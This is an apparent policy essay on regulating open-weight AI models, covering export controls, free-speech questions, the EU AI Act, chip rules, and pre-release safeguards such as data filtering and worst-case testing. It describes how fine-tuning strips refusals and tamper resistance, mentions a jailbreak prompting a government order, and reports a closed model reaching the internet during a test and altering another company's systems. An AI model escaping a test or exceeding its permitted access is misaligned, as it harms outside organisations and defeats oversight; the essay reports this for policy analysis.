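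A government has the most control over its own purchases. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review, a court suspended parts of these measures in March. An agency can also forbid its staff to run a Chinese model, and contractors may stop using it altogether to avoid keeping two systems. But these bans don't stop people who don't work for the government from using the models.

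The idea of making hosts liable for Chinese models, raised in 2025, came up again in 2026. It would affect inference providers most, because they would have to guarantee the security of models they didn't train and couldn't fully inspect. Many would probably stop offering these models even without a formal ban. Companies that run the models only for their own staff would be unaffected, unless the law counted that as hosting.

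### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment's protection of speech may limit US laws against publishing or sharing weights. In the 1990s, the US government used export controls to restrict encryption software. It retreated after a federal court ruled that source code was protected speech, according to polispandit's *Banning What Beats Us* (2026).

That precedent is weaker than it sounds. An appeals court panel upheld the ruling in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but the court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it because the government relaxed its rules. Weights also differ from source code, because programmers can read code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Still, researchers do publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them.

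*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, may be a better guide. An appeals court accepted that the code was speech, but upheld an order against posting it or knowingly linking to it because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A court could treat weights the same way. The program remained available despite the order, since many people outside the case had already copied it.

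In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it. The court relied mainly on the risk that China could obtain data about TikTok's American users. That reason would be much weaker for restricting downloaded weights, because a model running on a company's own server normally sends no data to its developer.

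*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), including a quick decision by the censor and prompt review by a court. Such deadlines would also help a developer whose model might be outdated within months.

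### How one letter switched off Fable 5

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how much easier it is to control a hosted model than published weights. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that this included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't identify its foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak behind the order also affected models that had been on sale for months (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

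A second letter, on 26 June, let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards. The government had withdrawn two models worldwide for almost three weeks without publishing a rule. President Macron warned, according to National Law Review, that a power to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them.

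The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Export controls apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner, but a Fable user only exchanges text with the model and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by distilling its answers. However, the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June.

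Sending someone the weights is much more likely to count as an export than giving them hosted access. The law therefore seems clearer for weights, but enforcement is much harder. If the government had sent Moonshot AI the same letter after 27 July, the company could only have removed its own files and closed its own service, because it had no way to switch off downloaded copies of K3.

### The European Union's AI Act

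The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its requirements. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. The developer then doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and business customers, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

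Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence generally doesn't qualify if it requires some commercial users to make a separate agreement, so K3's licence probably doesn't qualify.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whatever their licence. Developers of these models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly:

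operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations produce the prediction, as in inference, and about four more go into working out how to change the weights.

A large mixture-of-experts model can stay below the limit because the formula uses only active parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller but dense model, took about 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the limit. K3 activates 104 billion parameters, so it would exceed the limit at about 16 trillion tokens. The much smaller Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion, so K3 very probably did exceed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if it has comparable capabilities or impact.

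The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could end all use of a closed model in the EU. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its official files, stop offering its own service and cancel contracts with European providers, but downloaded copies would remain.

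The Act also imposes few duties on someone who removes a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. National authorities could still act against a company that built a dangerous product with the altered model.

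A government order against an AI service can leave the model's published weights available. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download DeepSeek-R1 and run it themselves.

### Controls on clouds and chips

Governments can also regulate the expensive hardware that the largest models need. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce risk after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Large data centres are an obvious candidate because they are much harder to hide than a weights file.

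BIS (2026) presented the American rule of November 2026 as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip controls by renting chips in other countries. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

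Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A Chinese company therefore can't easily avoid the rule by hiring someone else to do the work.

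The threshold is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. At NVIDIA's published speeds, that is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s.

The effect on Moonshot AI seems to have been immediate. Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026) cites a report that the company cancelled a $150 million deal to use B300s in Indonesia, though Moonshot hasn't confirmed this. At late November's rental prices, $150 million would rent roughly 1,600 to 1,800 B300s for a year, or eight to nine times the threshold.

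The rule may therefore slow the development of Moonshot AI's next model, but it does much less to limit the use of K3. Eight B300s are enough to run K3, and they amount to about 4% of the threshold. Even the 64 that Moonshot AI recommends for efficient service come to about 30%. The rule also doesn't apply to ordinary customers from other countries, so an American or European criminal can rent eight B300s without adding to the data centre's total.

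The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously told companies that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill, which Congress hasn't passed, to give it authority over remote access. A court could reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that authority.

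A government that wanted to catch people misusing K3 would need a much lower threshold. It could require clouds to identify everyone who rents eight or more advanced GPUs. This would help investigators trace an attack and probably deter some people, but a cloud that didn't read prompts would still have trouble telling an attacker from a company testing its own software.

Some researchers propose building the controls into the hardware. Certain chips can already produce an attestation, a signed record of the software they are running. The process works roughly like this:

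1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with that key.
3. A cloud company or regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

A more ambitious design would add a secure processor that could refuse to run any model not on the approved list. Protected areas of the chip could do these checks without exposing the user's data to the cloud company. A hospital, for example, could prove it was running an approved model without revealing patient records.

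This could work well for a closed group of data centres that all want to follow the same rules. For open-weight models in general, it has the same weakness as any block based on hashes, because altered weights no longer match the list. A list of banned files would therefore be easy to get around, and a list of approved files would block harmless new versions until someone had checked them. Chips already in use might not support the new checks.

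### Whether restriction moves misuse elsewhere

Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad export controls could push companies to countries with looser rules and leave governments knowing less about where models go. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States.

How strong this objection is depends on two numbers. Suppose 1,000 people use American inference providers to misuse a model, and the providers catch and stop a share d of them. If the government bans these services, a share q gives up, and the rest move to servers where nobody is watching. The number who continue is:

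without the ban: 1,000 × (1 − d)

with the ban: 1,000 × (1 − q)

The ban reduces misuse only if the share of misusers who give up because of it is larger than the share providers would have caught without it. If providers would have caught 20% of 1,000 misusers, 800 would have continued without the ban. With the ban, 500 continue if half give up, but 900 continue if only 10% do.

Nobody has good estimates of either number. Lazy or inexperienced offenders are probably the most likely to give up and the easiest for providers to catch. Well-funded attackers are unlikely to give up or be caught. Some attackers chose DeepSeek's models because they showed few visible safeguards, which suggests that some providers catch very little. If so, banning those providers would do more good than the objection implies. The case for leaving services open is strongest where providers monitor their customers,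 so it also supports requiring them to do so.

A ban on Chinese models would also affect honest users, who would lose a cheap model or have to move elsewhere. National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens that OpenRouter processed in mid-2026, so a ban would disrupt a lot of ordinary work. Just Security argues that if restrictions stopped American developers from publishing weights, many governments, universities and start-ups would build on Chinese models instead, because most can't afford to train a large model themselves.

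## Measures taken before release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". If a developer discovers a serious fault in a closed model three weeks after launch, it can withdraw the model and end the harm. If the weights have been published, the harm can continue for as long as people use them. If it continued at a steady rate for two years, the total harm would be about 35 times that of the first three weeks.

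A developer that waits, by contrast, can still publish next month. Waiting for more tests is worthwhile if:

p × d × H > C

Delaying a release for extra tests makes sense when p × d × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that the model is too dangerous to publish, d is the chance that the tests would reveal this, H is the harm from publishing such a model, and C is what users lose through the delay. If p is 2% and d is 50%, H must be more than 100 times C. Most users lose little from a short delay, especially if they can use the model through an API in the meantime. But if nobody runs a useful test during the delay, d is close to zero and waiting achieves almost nothing.

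### Access through an API before the weights

In a staged release, the developer first sells access through an API and publishes the weights later. During the first stage, it has all the controls of a closed model and can still postpone publishing the weights. Moonshot AI opened API access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July.

Outsiders learned little about K3 in that time. About five days after launch, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that access was still spotty and few people had been able to try the model. After a week, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, early users had found that K3 used far more tokens than American models and was much worse than the best of them at finding security flaws. Testers had to start without the technical report because Moonshot AI held it back until it published the weights, as The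 Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* shows.

Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 before the weights came out and published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline. The assessment covered only hacking, and the institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model. They based their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which tests only flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

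These results gave Moonshot AI some reason to go ahead. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76% on ExploitBench, more than twice K3's score. But K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. If the results had been alarming, Moonshot AI would have had four days to change its plans, and neither institute could have forced it to.

Moonshot AI had announced at launch when it would publish the weights, so the API stage was more of a waiting period than a test. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers instead publish a model only once there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. An API stage could help produce that evidence, but only if the developer is willing to postpone releasing the weights.

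Testers who have only API access can't train a model further or study its internal workings. UK AISI planned to wait until K3's weights were public before testing it on the same basis as other open-weight models. By then, the results could no longer affect the decision to release them. A developer could avoid this problem by giving a testing institute the weights privately before release.

An API test may give different results from a test of the weights. In a small audit of K3, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot AI's service, which filtered requests, with the official weights on another company's servers without such a filter. The results differed materially. Agarwal also switched off K3's reasoning when testing the weights on those servers, so the audit can't show how much of the difference came from the filter.

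Some problems take longer than eleven days to become public. MacCarthy gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that Meta offered through an API from 9 July 2026. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that a testing company's mistake had let the model reach the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems. If Meta had followed K3's timetable, it would have published the weights on 20 July, 16 days before the disclosure.

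Other recent API stages were also short, lasting 12 days for K3.1 Pro and 23 for Mistral Large 4. Mistral kept training Large 4 during its API stage, so outside tests of the preview didn't fully apply to the published version.

### Testing a deliberately modified model

Testing how often a model refuses dangerous requests shows little about what an attacker could do with the weights, since the attacker can remove the refusals. OpenAI therefore made and tested its own altered versions of gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. The larger gpt-oss model is a mixture of experts with about 117 billion weights, of which about 5 billion are active for each token.

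According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know before release whether an attacker could train the model to a "High" level of ability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

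In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who had good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Its staff first produced a version of the model that almost never refused requests, without reducing its general abilities. They then used the company's best methods to train versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI didn't publish any of these altered versions.

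Besides OpenAI's closed o3, the comparison included DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran additional tests.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
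| Biology, SecureBio's tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access |
| Hacking, OpenAI's tests | Equal or worse | Not compared |

No model in the study completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that even the altered version of gpt-oss did not reach the High level, and the company published gpt-oss.

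The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same extra training. But the study may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. Its training data was fairly small, its tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

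The gpt-oss test result also becomes less reliable with time. OpenAI could use only the methods available in August 2025, but attackers can apply any later improvement to the same weights. OpenAI expects that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

OpenAI also set the threshold and made the final decision itself. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that there was no external oversight and that a comparison with existing models sets a standard that shifts as new models are released. SecureBio was involved, which partly answers the first objection, but it had no power to stop the release.

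A worst-case test measures what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards, so the result is useful in deciding whether to publish the model even if every safeguard later fails. MacCarthy discusses a more general argument against testing open-weight models, that attackers will remove the safeguards anyway, but this doesn't apply to worst-case tests.

### Filtering the training data

Instead of teaching a model to refuse, a developer can try to prevent it from learning dangerous information in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with a filter that works in two steps:

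1. A program checks every document for terms on a list. About 92% of documents contain too few of them to need another check and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model reads the rest and removes those that seem to contain dangerous biology.

A stricter version skips the second step and removes every document the first step flags. The two-step filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

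O'Brien and colleagues trained several dense models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about biology relevant to weapons but did about as well on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

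Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which isn't much training in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think finding good data would be harder. The fairly harmless research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them passages containing the answers. An attacker could therefore supply documents or connect the model to a search tool. But someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds less than it would if it already had the knowledge. Legitimate biologists can also use documents or search tools to make up for the missing knowledge.

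These results may not apply to the largest models. Kimi K2 has about 150 times as many weights, and its developers trained it on 28 times as much text. A model of that size might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining text. Filtering also seems to be better at removing specialised knowledge than at changing general behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

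Halving the biology text seems to do much less than removing nearly all the dangerous material. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without the cut. Important facts usually appear in many documents, so a model can probably still learn most of them from the remaining half.

Filtering has also failed in a model that learns from genetic sequences instead of text. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the ability its developers had tried to remove came back after little further training. Some of the knowledge had never completely disappeared. Such a model can probably use patterns in the rest of its data to infer some of what was filtered out, so a filter that works on text may not be enough.

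In October 2026, Moonshot AI reported filtering the training data for K3.1 Pro, which is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from two later stages of training but kept general programming. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting security flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, so K3.1 Pro failed twice as often.

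That is a real reduction if the figures are right, but The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that nobody has independently verified them. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so filtering only slowed the increase in hacking ability from one model to the next. The comparison also doesn't show how easily further training could restore the missing skill. It may be fairly easy, because hacking draws heavily on the programming ability that Moonshot AI chose to keep.

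Moonshot AI said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit, because the best closed models set that frontier. Even without filtering, K3 was far behind them, so it would also have met the limit. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for hacking, so the company may also have had a legal reason to act.

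### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model's safeguards working after fine-tuning. One method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the safeguards withstand them. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a version called TAR. They claimed that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and left harmless abilities intact.

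Later tests were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues cite two independent studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model write less fluently and weakened unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own experiments partly for these reasons and partly because it was expensive and difficult to use. They also report that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer.

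O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal calculations when it processes a dangerous subject. It worked about as well as filtering until someone changed the weights. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective, so a company that adapted the model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

These methods probably fail because the model has already learned the dangerous information. Safety training mostly teaches the model to suppress what it has learned, and a little further training can reverse that. A model trained on data filtered to remove the information has to learn it from scratch, which takes much more data.

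Adding circuit breaking to filtering can still help, because it makes a model worse at using dangerous information in the prompt. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this was no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

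A developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model can't yet rely on tamper-resistant methods. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss them, which is a good reason to fund more research.

### Keeping the strongest models closed

A developer can also publish smaller or older models and keep its best ones closed. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, Google publishes Gemma but not Gemini, and Mistral kept Mistral-medium closed when it published Mixtral. This protects the closed models better than any safeguard in the weights, because attackers can't alter weights without access to them.

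A withheld model can still leak, as Mistral-medium's predecessor did. A bigger weakness of withholding is that another developer may publish an equally capable model. If five companies can each build such a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do so is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A single company that withholds a hacking model therefore probably gains only four to seven months, the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones, and less if others catch up sooner.

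A model's size and age are also weak evidence of whether it is safe to publish. Models small enough for a gaming PC can match the best closed models of about a year earlier, so a developer needs to test its small models too. A decision to withhold weights may also be temporary. In August 2026, according to MacCarthy, Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of the closed model involved in the security incident.

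Özcan and colleagues suggest an intermediate option, in which only verified users could get the weights of the most advanced models, and only for approved purposes. This could work for a few well-protected institutions. If it included thousands of researchers, it would have the same weakness as LLaMA's download gate, where a single leak made the weights public.

### Costs and adoption

Withholding weights harms research the most, because outsiders can't examine the internal workings of the strongest models. It also protects the leading companies from competitors that would build on their weights. The economic loss is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they acknowledge there is little direct evidence about open-weight AI. Much of the benefit of open weights would remain if developers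 withheld only their most dangerous models.

The other measures burden users less. An API stage delays private use by days or weeks, and if the model passes, a worst-case test only delays its release. Filtering involves more of a trade-off. Moonshot AI says open-weight models can help organisations find flaws in old software that receives little attention, but a model that is worse at attacking software is probably also worse at finding these flaws.

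A cautious developer bears the burden of these measures alone. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, but DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of its release without presenting comparable evaluations. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers emphasises safeguards before release, but Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish.

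The table shows which developers had reported using each measure by late 2026. It isn't a complete survey.

| Measure | Developers and models |
|---|---|
| API before weights | Moonshot AI (K3 and K3.1 Pro), Mistral (Large 4) |
| Worst-case testing | OpenAI (gpt-oss) |
| Filtering of training data | OpenAI (gpt-oss, biology), Moonshot AI (K3.1 Pro, hacking); Google and Meta have also mentioned filtering |
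| Tamper-resistant training | O'Brien and colleagues (research models with circuit breaking) |
| Keeping stronger models closed | OpenAI, Google, Meta (Muse Spark 1.1), Mistral (Mistral-medium in 2023) |

Developers also differ in how much they disclose. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A month later, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the major developers that mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore often can't tell a careful filter from a superficial one without testing the model, which most people can do only after publication.
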